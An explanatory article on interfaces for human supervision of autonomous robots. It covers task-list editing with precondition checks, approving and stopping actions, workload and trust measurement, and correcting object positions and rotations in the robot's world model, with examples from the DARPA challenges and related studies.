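# Interfaces for supervising autonomous robots: editing tasks, correcting object positions, approving actions and stopping the robot

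## What a supervisor of an autonomous robot does

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches its progress and steps in when something goes wrong. A computer on the machine runs the fast control loops, reading the sensors many times a second, comparing the readings with a target and correcting the motors. The supervisor of a warehouse robot, for example, tells it to fetch a box but doesn't set the angles of its joints. Such robots can carry out whole tasks unaided, but they still misjudge where an object is or meet a situation that nobody programmed for, so someone has to be able to correct them.

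The idea grew out of remote manipulation in places people could not easily reach, and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, did more than anyone to develop it. The older method, teleoperation, in which a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance, works badly when the signal is delayed. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, so a person steering an arm there has to move it a little, stop, wait for the picture and move again. Sending the robot a goal instead of each movement removes most of the waiting. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan traces this solution to his 1967 work with his colleague Ferrell, and adds that it helps even without a delay, since a distant person often reacts too slowly to prevent a collision or save a slipping object. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan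 and Verplank, 1978) applied the analysis to underwater vehicles and their arms.

Sheridan describes a supervisor who sends the robot goals, constraints, plans and orders, and receives reports on what it has accomplished and where it is having difficulty, with raw sensor data on request. This description also applies when the robot is nearby. One station can serve several robots, and the number that one person can handle at once is called fan-out.

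Supervision sits between teleoperation and full autonomy, where nobody intervenes. *Supervised Autonomy* (Cheng and Zelinsky, 2001) assigns the basic functions of perception and action to the robot, while the person gives it qualitative instructions. In practice, one person moves between more and less direct control within a single session. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes an interface for rescue robots that offers three levels of control side by side. At the lowest level, the person drives the robot with a gamepad. At the middle level, the person orders single actions, such as pointing a camera on the arm at a chosen spot. At the highest level, the robot runs a whole mission while the person watches.

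### Director and the two DARPA challenges

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge for disaster-response robots in June 2015. The eight tasks included driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The organisers restricted the network link for part of the course so that robots had to act partly on their own. MIT's team ran Atlas, a humanoid from Boston Dynamics, through its own interface, Director. The paper *Director*, by Marion, Fallon and colleagues, describes two main windows. The task panel listed the steps of each task and paused at set points so the supervisor could accept or reject things such as a footstep plan. The other window showed a 3D view of the robot and the objects around it, with tools for correcting an object's position or moving the limbs directly. Atlas got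 through the course in under an hour on both competition days, though it skipped or failed some tasks. When the link dropped during one walk, the robot finished walking and stood balancing by itself. Several people shared the supervision at the finals, but one person normally ran the robot outside competition.

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021, required each team to have a single supervisor, the only person allowed to communicate with its robots once they had entered the course. In the final, each team had 60 minutes to search underground passages for 40 objects, such as backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. Teams scored a point for each report that named an object correctly and placed it within 5 m of its true position, and a cap on the number of reports discouraged guessing. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari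 and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team won with walking and flying robots. In the first two rounds, its supervisor worked across several computers, and supervisor errors made up a significant fraction of all mistakes. For the final, the team put everything on one computer. The supervisor assigned areas to explore, checked the objects that the robots had detected, and mostly left the routes to the robots. Tranzatto and colleagues call this a shift from "operator" to "supervisor", although much of the literature uses "operator" for both.

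Both accounts come from the teams that built the interfaces, and their supervisors knew the robots far better than an ordinary user would.

### One cycle of the robot's work

This invented example shows where a supervisor can act. A wheeled robot with one arm works in a tool room. Five tools lie on a bench (a drill, a hammer, a wrench, a screwdriver and a pair of pliers), and the robot has to return each one to its place on the shelves. Its gripper can tolerate a position error of up to 2 cm. If the drill's stored position is off by more than that, the gripper misses the drill or knocks it aside. The supervisor sits at a screen in the next room. The robot repeats the following cycle.

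1. It senses. Cameras and a laser scanner sweep the bench and produce images and a cloud of 3D points.
2. It updates its world model, the stored estimate of which objects exist, what they are and where they are. Software fits a 3D model of each tool to the points and records the tool's pose, meaning its position together with its orientation. Here the supervisor can edit objects. Suppose the world model has the drill 3 cm to the left of where it really lies. That is outside the gripper's tolerance, so the supervisor drags the drill's outline into place on the screen.
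3. It chooses a task. A task is a unit of work that the robot can carry out by itself and report as done or failed, such as "pick up the drill", and the task list holds the tasks it intends to do, in order. Here the supervisor can edit tasks, for example by deleting the ones for the hammer because a colleague still needs it.
4. It plans a motion, a path for wheels and arm that reaches the drill without hitting the bench. Here the supervisor can approve or refuse. Under approval by consent the robot waits for a yes; under approval by exception it goes ahead unless a veto arrives in time.
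5. It executes the motion, and the fast control loops do their work. Starting, pausing and stopping act here, and so does a takeover, in which the supervisor moves the arm by teleoperation.
6. It reports the task as done or failed, the task list shows the new status, and the cycle begins again.

An error at one step carries over to all the later ones. If the drill's estimated position is off by 3 cm in step 2, step 4 can produce a smooth plan to an empty patch of bench, and a supervisor who looks only at the plan may well approve it. Dragging the drill's outline to the correct position takes seconds, but recovering a drill that the gripper has pushed off the bench may take much longer, if the robot can do it at all.

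Director has nearly the same loop, but with three paths through it. On the outer path, the robot goes from sensing to motion while the supervisor watches. If something fails, the supervisor can adjust the objects and let the planner continue, or work at a lower level and specify hand positions and joint angles. After each motion, the supervisor can return to the outer path. Over the two competition runs, people interrupted the automatic sequence four times, and each time a person had noticed the problem before the software flagged anything. Marion and colleagues had already turned most of the failures they could foresee into questions for the supervisor, which left mainly failures they had not foreseen. The supervisor therefore has to watch steps 5 and 6 closely, even when the robot reports its own failures.

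Some interfaces offer fewer of these controls. At the supervisory level of Hector UI, the person sees the planned route and the task list, can pause or stop the robot, and answers questions such as whether a detected victim is real. Fabian and von Stryk note that the person must halt the mission before making a change that the running behaviour does not support.

### Workload, trust, reliance and situation awareness

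Tests of an interface measure the supervisor as well as the robot, because a robot can return all five tools and still leave its supervisor exhausted, or so comfortable that they don't notice the next misplaced drill.

Workload is the mental and physical demand on the supervisor. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) treats it as the burden on a person of doing what the job requires. Workload can be high even when the results are good. It can also be high when the job looks easy, because watching for rare events is boring and can be very taxing. This should concern anyone designing for a supervisor who mostly watches.

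The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the questionnaire that researchers most often use for it. After a task, people rate six scales, which the software converts to numbers from 0 to 100:

| Scale | What the person rates | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | Low to high |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, controlling | Low to high |
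| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | Low to high |
| Performance | Success in reaching the goals, and satisfaction with it | Good to poor |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work for that result | Low to high |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress and discouragement, as against contentment | Low to high |

The performance scale runs from good to poor so that a higher number always means more load. NASA's manual warns that this order has confused some people.

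The original procedure has a second part. The person sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of that task. Each scale thus collects a weight between 0 and 5, and the weights add up to 15. With *r* for a rating and *w* for a weight, the two versions of the score are:

- weighted score = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15
- raw score = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₆) / 6

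Suppose the tool-room supervisor gives ratings of 70 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 60 for temporal demand, 30 for performance, 50 for effort and 40 for frustration. The raw score is 260/6, or about 43. If the weights, in the same order, are 5, 0, 4, 1, 3 and 2, the weighted score is 850/15, or about 57. The low physical rating reduces the raw score but doesn't affect the weighted score, because its weight is 0.

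A gap of that size also appears with real respondents. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) had seven people complete the full procedure after reading a chart. Their scores averaged 51.81 raw and 65.29 weighted. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 seconds for the ten people who gave ratings only. The sample is tiny, but the arithmetic that produces the gap applies generally. Hart found 29 studies that compared how well the two versions detect differences between conditions; some favored the raw version, some favored the weighted one and some found no difference. Either version will do for comparing two interfaces within one experiment, but comparing a raw score from one study with a weighted score from another is a mistake. There is also no agreed "redline" above which workload is too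 high, so a score of 57 means little without a score from the same people doing the same job with a different interface.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the supervisor actually lets the robot do. Supervisors seldom understand a complex system fully, so trust guides how much they rely on it. Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse when they reject capabilities that would have helped them. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is in the current situation.

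Nobody can observe trust directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the existing measures into questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals such as brain activity. Questionnaires are the most common, but Kohn and colleagues complain that newcomers too often invent their own without validating them. The baggage-screening study *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* used an established questionnaire, the 12-item Checklist of Trust between People and Automation, with answers on a seven-point scale. It also used a log of decisions to calculate how often screeners agreed with the aid when it signalled a forbidden object, and how often they agreed when it signalled none.

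A log of approvals in the tool room would give a similar figure, but the approval rate doesn't show what share of the bad proposals the supervisor rejected, so the log should record that too. Suppose that, of 50 proposed grasps, 40 are sound and 10 aim at the wrong spot. A supervisor who accepts 38 of the sound grasps and 8 of the bad ones has an approval rate of 92% but has caught only 2 of the 10 errors.

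Questionnaires cannot replace such a log. Some studies find that stated trust and behaviour are closely related, while others find large gaps. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites both kinds, including one that introduced the term "trust reliance paradox" for the mismatch. A supervisor may report little trust in the robot but still approve everything, perhaps for lack of time to check.

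Situation awareness is knowing what the robot and its surroundings are doing, what that means and what will happen next. An out-of-date camera image can reduce it, so Hector UI shows the delay and frame rate in the corner of each camera view. In the best-known direct measure, developed by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, the experimenter freezes a simulation at unannounced moments, blanks the screens and asks questions with known answers. In the tool room, these might be which tool is in the gripper, whether the drill is within reach and what the robot will do after this task. The score is the share of correct answers. Freezing is awkward with a real robot in motion, so some experimenters ask the questions while the work continues, which adds to the supervisor's work. Others ask people to rate their own awareness afterwards, but these ratings miss whatever people failed to notice.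 A workload score cannot replace these measures, because situation awareness rose with workload in some of the studies Hart surveyed, fell with it in others and showed no relation to it in others.

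## Letting the supervisor add, delete and reorder tasks

The robot acts on every task in the list, so the software stores each task's state, preconditions (what must be true before it can start) and postconditions (what should be true once it has finished) as well as its name. The supervisor usually sees only the name and state, so an edit that looks harmless can leave the robot stuck.

### Task states and dependencies

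*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot, an assistant that helped a single supervisor deploy a team of robots in the Subterranean Challenge. Its database records each task as pending, active, successful or failed. An interface that lets people edit the task list needs two more states, paused and forbidden.

| State | Meaning | What can happen next |
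|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The task has not started | It starts when its turn comes and its preconditions hold |
| Active | The robot is carrying it out | It ends as done or failed, or the supervisor pauses it |
| Paused | The robot began it and is holding still | It resumes, starts again or leaves the list |
| Done | The robot finished and the postconditions hold | The supervisor can reset it if the world changes |
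| Failed | An error occurred, or the postconditions don't hold | The robot retries it, or the supervisor skips or deletes it |
| Forbidden | The supervisor has ruled it out | It stays ruled out until the supervisor lifts the ban |

Deleting a task removes it from the current plan, while forbidding it also keeps it out of later plans. If the supervisor deletes "pick up the hammer" and the hammer stays on the bench, a planner whose goal is an empty bench will add the task again the next time it runs. If the supervisor forbids the task instead, the ban stays on record and the planner has to work around it.

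Every task in Copilot follows the same template of checking preconditions, executing, and then checking postconditions. The postcondition check is needed because a gripper can close without grasping the drill.

Deleting a task can leave the robot unable to do the next one. In the tool room, "pick up the hammer" requires an empty gripper and a hammer on the bench, and ends with the hammer in the gripper. "Put the hammer on its shelf" requires the hammer in the gripper and ends with the gripper empty. Suppose the robot is already picking up the hammer when a colleague asks to keep it, so the supervisor deletes "put the hammer on its shelf". The robot is then still holding the hammer when it reaches the next task, "pick up the wrench", which requires an empty gripper. If the software doesn't check preconditions, the robot pushes the hammer into the wrench. If the software checks them only when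 a task starts, the robot stops with the hammer in its gripper, perhaps after the supervisor has looked away.

It is better to check at the moment of the edit. The software can do this by running through the list on paper, so to speak:

1. Start from the current world model and assume that the active task will succeed.
2. Take the next task and compare its preconditions with that predicted state. If they hold, apply the task's postconditions to the state and go on to the next task.
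3. At the first task whose preconditions fail, stop and show the supervisor the reason, for example "Pick up the wrench: the gripper will still be holding the hammer".

This check takes one comparison per task, so it can run after every edit, and it works equally well for adding and reordering. It would also catch the mistake if a supervisor dragged "pick up the wrench" between the two hammer tasks, but it cannot catch violations of conditions that nobody wrote down.

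Once the software has found the conflict, it can offer repairs, such as putting the hammer back on the bench or restoring the deleted task. It shouldn't pick one without telling the supervisor, because the right repair depends on why the supervisor made the edit. Here the colleague wants the hammer, so the bench is a good place for it. If the supervisor had deleted the task because the shelf was broken, the hammer might belong in a box.

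Deleting the active task takes more care. If the gripper is halfway through closing, the software can't assume either that it is empty or that it is holding something. The arm has to stop in a safe position, and then the sensors have to take new readings before the software can check the remaining tasks. If the robot has already lifted the hammer, the list also needs a task for putting it down.

Some dependencies are explicit links between tasks. Each Copilot task has a duration, an earliest start time, a latest end time and links to the tasks it depends on. When a supervisor deletes a task that others depend on, the interface can refuse, delete the dependent tasks too, or ask whether someone has already done what those tasks require. The last option is easy to forget, but it is often the one people want, because a colleague next to the robot may have done the job by hand.

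Larger tasks avoid some of these conflicts. In *HiMe* (2026), a model writes the robot's plan and treats picking up an object and placing it somewhere as a single action, so the supervisor can't delete one without the other. But the supervisor also can't insert a step between them, such as holding a tool up to the camera to read its label.

On the first day of the Robotics Challenge finals, MIT's humanoid fell while climbing out of a car it had driven, after its task sequence omitted a step. During the drive, a controller held the robot's ankle on the throttle, and the sequence had no step to switch that controller off. The ankle ended up in the wrong position, the supervisors tried to correct it by hand, and the robot fell out of the car as it stood up. Marion and colleagues explain that the laboratory had no room to practise driving and climbing out in succession, so the team hadn't discovered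 the omission. They added the missing step overnight, and the robot climbed out as planned on the second day. A precondition on the exit task, "throttle controller off", would have paused the list before the robot moved.

### Director's queue and task panel

Director, MIT's interface, runs its list as an asynchronous task queue. Only the task at the top is active, and it may take any amount of time to finish. If it raises an error, the queue pauses and the panel describes the failure in red. When the supervisor resumes the queue, Director runs the failed task again from the beginning, unless the supervisor has selected a different one.

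Picking up a drill takes seven tasks. In the first, "fit drill", the software locates the drill, and in the second the supervisor confirms the result. The software then plans the arm's reach, and the supervisor confirms that too. The fifth task, "execute plan", only sends the plan to the robot and is done immediately. The sixth, "wait for execution", monitors the movement until it ends, and the seventh closes the gripper. Seeing "execute plan" marked as done while the arm is still moving could easily mislead a supervisor, so names that match what a person can see would help.

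Retrying a task from the beginning is sensible for fitting and planning, because those tasks change nothing in the physical world. Retrying a movement is riskier, because the first attempt may have changed the scene. If the arm has knocked the drill over, the retry will rely on the drill's old position, so the supervisor may need to go back further and select "fit drill" again.

The task panel has a tab for each of the eight competition tasks. The middle of each tab shows the task list as a tree, with larger tasks divided into smaller ones. Parameters, such as which hand to use, are on the left, and buttons for running single steps manually are on the right. The supervisor can let the list run continuously, pause it, or step through one task at a time.

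These controls were useful after the fall from the car, which had broken an actuator in the robot's right arm. The team switched all one-handed plans to the left arm with a single toggle. They also skipped the automatic steps that the broken wrist made impossible, such as pushing the door open, and did those by teleoperation. Skipping individual steps limited the delay to the part of the job that needed the broken wrist. Opening the door took 228 seconds longer than on the second day, when the arm was working again, but the time to walk through it, which the automatic sequence handled on both days, differed by only one second.

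Marion and colleagues also timed a valve-turning job in the laboratory, with ten trials for each of four versions of the interface, from teleoperation to the full task panel. Automatic perception and planning shortened the job, and the times were more predictable when the panel ran the sequence than under teleoperation. One person performed all the trials, so the result shows what a practised user gains.

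The panel was meant to let anyone on the team run the robot, and in normal operation the supervisor only had to give simple inputs, such as clicking anywhere on the door in a camera image. But when a task failed, the supervisor needed training and knowledge of that sequence to work around the failure and resume the list at the right place. The supervisor also couldn't create a new job. An experienced programmer had written every sequence in advance, and each one took significant time.

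### Ways of adding a task

An editor for the humanoid robot Nadia removes part of that restriction. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (Calvert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes how a supervisor builds a sequence while the robot is switched on and in the field. The supervisor presses a button to add an action to the list, then drags a ring with two footprints to show where the robot should stand, or a translucent hand to show where its hand should go. The software stores these positions relative to an object, so a door-opening sequence still works at another door. The supervisor can tick a checkbox to have the robot run through the list automatically, or press a button to execute only the selected action.

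Calvert and colleagues note that their editor didn't preview the whole robot at its destination or calculate whether the robot could reach its target from there. A supervisor could therefore add a task that looked ordinary but walked the robot into a table. An editor should check feasibility along with the preconditions, before it adds the task to the list.

When a robot's main job is to travel, the supervisor can often specify a task by choosing a point on a map. In the interface that Kaufmann and colleagues built, the 3D map shows a trail of points along which the robots can travel safely. The supervisor clicks on a point and uses a menu to send a robot there or have it drop a radio relay, without having to find and select the robot first. Choosing from these points also makes the supervisor less likely to send a robot somewhere it can't go. However, a click on a map isn't enough to specify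 a task like loosening four particular screws.

For a manipulation task, the supervisor has to specify an object and an action as well as a place. In the SUPVIS Justin experiments, astronauts on the International Space Station commanded a humanoid robot on the ground. They saw the view from its head camera, with the objects it had detected outlined, and clicked on an object to see a small set of actions the robot could perform on it. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiments as a demonstration of task-level supervision in which the robot planned and executed locally. In Surface Avatar, a later series of experiments from the station, astronauts commanded several robots and could switch between task commands and more direct control.

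A filtered menu shows only the commands that make sense for an object, so the supervisor can't choose one that doesn't. For a task that will run later, the filter has to use the state predicted for when the task starts. If the gripper is full now but will be empty two tasks from now, a filter based on the current state would hide "pick up the wrench", even though the supervisor could validly add it to the end of the list.

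A supervisor who commands one action at a time must also wait for each to finish before choosing the next. Senft, Hagenow and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, built an interface called Drawing Board to remove that wait. The supervisor drags a box over part of the live video, picks the type of object, and ticks actions in order. Boxing four screws and ticking "loosen" and "move" adds both actions for all four. Arrows on the video show where each object will go, and a list beside it, the "game plan", shows how the software has interpreted the supervisor's input.

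### What the task-level authoring study found

Senft and colleagues compared Drawing Board with two simpler interfaces. The first, a point-and-click design modelled on SUPVIS Justin, carried out single actions and took parameters, such as a grasp angle, as numbers. In the second, people typed the gripper's position and rotation into six boxes. Eighteen engineering students, with an average age of 19.6 and some exposure to programming, used all three interfaces in varying order. They controlled a real robot arm from home over a video call with a delay of about a second.

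Participants had up to 15 minutes with each interface for a training task and four further tasks: moving two boxes, loosening four screws and putting them away, finding a particular drawer and inspecting its contents, and wiping an area clean. The drawer task suits short lists of actions. To automate it in one go, someone would have to program loops and conditions, and the robot would have to read labels. With Drawing Board, the person moved the camera, read the labels, and then queued the few actions that made sense.

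The two higher-level interfaces, Drawing Board and point-and-click, both beat typing coordinates on task score, workload and usability, and did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three. The robot worked alone for longer with Drawing Board. Its stretches of uninterrupted movement, counting only those over 10 seconds, averaged about 26 seconds longer than with point-and-click. Fourteen people preferred Drawing Board, three preferred point-and-click and one preferred typing coordinates.

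The list freed the supervisor's time but didn't get more of the job done. One participant used the time to message a friend. The list also helped people remember which screws they had dealt with. With single commands, some forgot to loosen a screw or loosened one twice.

Both interfaces may have been too easy to use for the study to distinguish between them. They had very low workload scores of 14 and 11 on the NASA Task Load Index, and scored around 80 out of 100 on a usability scale. Drawing Board differed from the other interface in both its queue and its graphical way of setting parameters. Participants praised both features, so the preference can't be credited to the queue alone. Senft and colleagues did not study how people recover when a queued action fails, which matters because a failure early in a long list can spoil everything after it.

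### When software edits the list too

After an earlier round of the Subterranean Challenge, the organisers cut the number of people each team could have in the staging area from ten to five. The team built Copilot to replace the colleague who had been reading paper checklists to the supervisor. The first version showed a scrolling list with the next four tasks at the top. The supervisor had less to remember, but still had to start most tasks, do part of the work and confirm the result. The list grew with every robot added and became inefficient when the supervisor had to postpone tasks and work out of order.

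For the final, the team automated more tasks and put each robot's tasks next to that robot's status. A mission with four robots has about 60 tasks for setup and deployment alone. A planner recalculates the schedule about every 1.5 seconds, and whenever a task runs late or the supervisor changes strategy. If no schedule meets all the deadlines, the planner relaxes some of them and, in critical cases, notifies the supervisor. Copilot retries a failed task several times before reporting it. The supervisor can reset finished tasks if a robot has to restart.

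In one preliminary run of the final event, the team sent six robots into the course in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. In the earlier round, without Copilot, deployment had taken more than 5.5 minutes per robot on average. Deployment was much faster in the later run, but the interface, the degree of automation and the team's experience had all changed between the two rounds. Kaufmann and colleagues left a structured assessment of the supervisor's workload for future work.

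A planner that updates the schedule every 1.5 seconds will overwrite the supervisor's edits, such as dragging a task to third place, if it recalculates from the old goals. The interface should store each edit as a constraint, such as "robot 2 goes before robot 1", and pass it to the planner, which must respect it in every later schedule. The interface should also keep the rows still while someone is dragging one.

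IMPACT, a US military testbed for controlling many unmanned vehicles, has a task manager with one queue for the person and one for the software, and tasks can move between them in either direction. A "working agreement", set up beforehand, determines which tasks the software takes and under what conditions. The supervisor can create new tasks, and the software also extracts some from chat messages. Because the extraction is sometimes wrong, the chat stays visible beside the queues so the supervisor can compare them. The designers expected the task manager to reduce forgetting when people are interrupted and to make responsibilities clear, and they planned to test this in later experiments.

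### When human edits help a schedule and when they harm it

An automated scheduler searches for the schedule that scores best on a formula its designers chose. It can do this far faster than a person, but the formula includes only the factors the designers thought of. Letting a supervisor edit the schedule is useful because they can account for factors the designers left out.

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues review earlier attempts to combine planning by people and algorithms. In vehicle-routing experiments, human intervention led to better routes, though people varied in how well they worked with the software. In a drone-planning study with only six participants, the best plans by the official criteria, mission time and target value, came from the version in which people couldn't change the formula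 used to rate plans. Participants who could change it also weighed risk and distance, which the official score ignored. Participants rated the version that gave them the most control highest. The official score can't show whether their changes did harm, because that depends on whether risk should have counted.

Clare and colleagues then tested the idea under time pressure. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and, with permission, destroyed them. One group used a fixed formula, a second could choose one of five goals at a time, such as covering ground or saving fuel, and a third could choose any combination of the five. All of them could also try out edits by dragging an unassigned task into the schedule. The software then worked out a new plan around that task, and the screen showed the current, proposed and edited schedules side by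 side.

Changing the goals did not significantly improve overall mission performance. The group that could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than the others and rated its own performance and confidence highest, though one participant in it complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The group limited to a single goal found more targets in the opening minutes of one mission, when the orders put searching first. It also changed its settings an average of 28.3 times in 20 minutes, compared with 12.4 for the group that could combine goals. Three people destroyed a target when the orders forbade it, all of them in the single-goal group. Clare and colleagues think the constant switching made such errors more likely, although three people are too few to establish this.

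Editing can also take time away from the work itself. In Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, 12 people supervised four simulated drones that had to reach targets within fixed time windows. People could request a later window, and earlier requests were more likely to be approved. One group had a plain table of times, and a second had a coloured timeline. A third had a timeline that also highlighted future periods of high workload and recommended changes to relieve them. A fourth had a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it.

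When a session had seven unexpected events, scores were similar across the displays. When it had 13, the group that received recommendations did significantly worse than all the others, including the group with the plain table. Its members kept requesting delays to smooth out the later schedule while current tasks needed attention. Cummings and Mitchell describe them as fixated on optimising the whole schedule. The display contributed to this by highlighting a predicted bottleneck 15 minutes away as strongly as one in the next five minutes. The distant one was much less certain, but under pressure people treated them as equally likely. The recommendations were also local, so fixing one conflict could create another later.

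Each display had only three users, so this is a tentative warning, but it is plausible enough to guide design. Predictions should fade the further they are in the future, and the task that needs attention now should stay visible while the supervisor edits later ones. The interface can also show how much an edit would help before the supervisor spends time on it. Adjusting a schedule that the software has already optimised for the same goal is usually not worth a busy supervisor's time. An edit is most likely to help when the supervisor knows something that the formula doesn't include, such as a changed order or a colleague who needs the hammer.

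### Lists that a model writes while the robot works

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, which can include a robot's next action. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected one such model, GPT Astra, to a Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot first explored the room and stored what it saw. A person could then give it a request in plain language. The model combined skills from a small library as it went along, including navigating, picking, placing and opening a drawer. Each skill returned its result, so the model could choose differently after a failure.

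One request was "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?", followed by an instruction to throw out the bad carton. The robot responded with a sequence of actions that no programmer had written. Because the medicine was out of sight, it used its stored images to find the right drawer. It then opened the drawer with its right hand, gave the medicine to the person and disposed of the carton with its left hand.

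This is the easiest way to add tasks, but the supervisor then has to read a plan that nobody has seen before. MIT's team could rehearse its eight sequences for months and knew where each was likely to fail. With this method, each new request produces a new plan, and a mishap such as a dropped carton may also produce one.

The automatic check described earlier still works because the skills are fixed, even if their order isn't. For example, "pick" always needs a free hand. But the check can't detect whether the model has misinterpreted the request. If the model misclassifies fresh milk as spoiled, "pick up the carton" and "put it in the bin" still meet all their preconditions. Only someone who reads the plan and can see which carton it refers to will catch the error. Each line should therefore name the object, highlight it in the camera picture and give the reason for choosing it. In HiMe,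 the model can add a short purpose in brackets after a task, which is a simple way to give that reason.

How much of a robot's plan a supervisor can read depends on how its model plans. HiMe's model writes a list that marks one task as current and the others as done or pending, so a supervisor could look ahead and delete a task. *HumanCLAW* (2026) describes a system that chooses one skill at a time, in a loop that runs in under a second, without a fixed plan. This system can adapt quickly, but it has no list to edit. Its supervisor can change the request or restrict the available skills, but would need a separate forecast of the next few steps to intervene earlier.

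Where a task list exists, the model may rewrite it after any failure. The interface should then mark the changes, since a supervisor who has read ten lines will not reread them carefully to find the new one. The supervisor's bans must also still apply after the rewrite. If the supervisor forbids "throw away the milk", the software that launches the skills should enforce the ban, because the model may not follow a ban that is only written in its instructions.

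Tasks marked "done" also need checking. Wang and colleagues point out that feedback on success helps a planning model recover from failures, but that a faulty success detector can mislead it. If the detector wrongly reports that the carton is in the bin, the model will move on to the next task and the list will show a tick. Showing a picture taken at the end of each task lets the supervisor check the tick.

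In the experiments by Senft, Clare and Cummings, people wrote the task list themselves or adjusted a scheduler whose goals they knew. Those experiments didn't measure how reliably people would spot one wrong line in a plausible plan that a model had just generated. Until someone measures this, designers should assume that supervisors will miss some errors, and should have the robot ask for approval before any task that it can't undo.

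## Letting the supervisor correct which objects exist and where they are

Even a valid task such as "Pick up the drill" will fail if the robot's world model has the drill in the wrong place. Checking the task list against the world model can't reveal this error, because the check assumes the world model is correct. Someone who can see the bench, in person or through a camera, has to notice the error and needs a quick way to correct it.

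### Four errors and the control for each

| Error | Example in the tool room | What happens if nobody corrects it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The pliers are on the bench but not in the world model | The robot leaves them behind or hits them with its arm | Add |
| False detection | A shadow appears as a second wrench | The robot reaches for nothing | Delete |
| Wrong pose | The world model has the drill 3 cm too far left | The gripper misses the drill or knocks it aside | Move and rotate |
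| Wrong label | The hammer appears as a wrench | The robot uses the wrong grasp and the wrong shelf | Rename |

Deleting an object needs more caution than adding one, because motion planners steer around only the objects in their model of the scene. The arm may hit an object that the supervisor deleted by mistake, while an object added by mistake only causes a needless detour. The interface should therefore show the latest camera picture of the spot before it deletes anything. The planner should also keep treating the raw sensor points there as an obstacle until a new scan shows free space.

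An object's label determines which 3D model the software fits and which grasps it considers, so when the supervisor changes a label from "wrench" to "hammer", the software has to fit the hammer's model from scratch.

Supervisors can make some corrections without a 3D view. *SENT Map* (2025) describes a map that a model writes as readable text from images and the supervisor's descriptions. The supervisor can fix a wrong label in the text before the planner uses it, or add a fact that no camera could supply, such as whose mug is on the table. Missing structures are easier to add visually. In *Human Interaction for Collaborative Semantic SLAM using Extended Reality* (2025), when the mapping software fails to recognise a room, the supervisor creates it by selecting its four walls with hand gestures in a virtual copy of the building.

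### Object templates: correct one pose and every motion follows

An object template is a 3D model of an object with stored grasp points and actions. Many papers call it an affordance or affordance template, after a psychologist's term for what an object lets someone do with it. *Affordance Templates for Shared Robot Control* (Hart, Dinh and Hambuchen, 2014) describes the templates for Valkyrie, a NASA humanoid that competed in the 2013 DARPA Robotics Challenge trials. To turn a valve, the supervisor placed a 3D wheel over the valve in the point cloud. Coloured hands attached to the wheel showed where the robot's hand would wait, where it would grasp and where the turn would end. Director's templates also stored where the robot should stand and what posture it should take before grasping.

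The template stores all these places relative to the object. Let *p* be the object's position in the room, *R* its rotation, and *q* a grasp point in the object's own coordinates. The grasp point in the room is then:

- *g* = *p* + *Rq*

The software also applies *R* to the stored orientation of the hand. When the supervisor corrects the pose, only *p* and *R* change, and the software recalculates where each stored point lies in the room. If the supervisor moves the drill 3 cm to the right, the approach, the grasp and the lift all move 3 cm to the right too.

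Errors in rotation are harder to see and can do more damage. Suppose the hammer has a handle 0.40 m long, and the robot grasps it at the end. The software has located the head correctly, at (1.00, 0.50) m on the bench, but has recorded a rotation of 0° when the true one is 5°. In the hammer's coordinates, with the origin at the head, the grasp point is (0.40, 0), so the software sends the gripper to (1.40, 0.50). The end of the handle is really at (1.00 + 0.40 cos 5°, 0.50 + 0.40 sin 5°), or about (1.398, 0.535). The gripper arrives 3.5 cm away, which exceeds its tolerance of 2 cm.

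If one spot on the model is correctly located, a rotation error of *θ* moves a point at distance *d* from that spot by 2*d* sin(*θ*/2). With an error of 5°, the robot could still grasp the handle up to about 23 cm from the head. To grasp the handle at its end, the robot needs the rotation to be correct to within about 2.9°. A supervisor who looks only at the head will see a perfect match, so it is worth checking the far end of any long object. An interface can help by letting the supervisor pin one end of the model and swing the other.

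When the planned grasp looks wrong, the supervisor may be able to drag either the whole object or only the grasp point. If a hammer's pose is wrong, dragging the grasp point fixes only that grasp, and the other stored points stay in the wrong place. If the pose is right but the grasp point is on a slippery part of the handle, the supervisor needs to edit the template. The two edits should look different on the screen. After either one, the software must discard any motion it planned from the old values.

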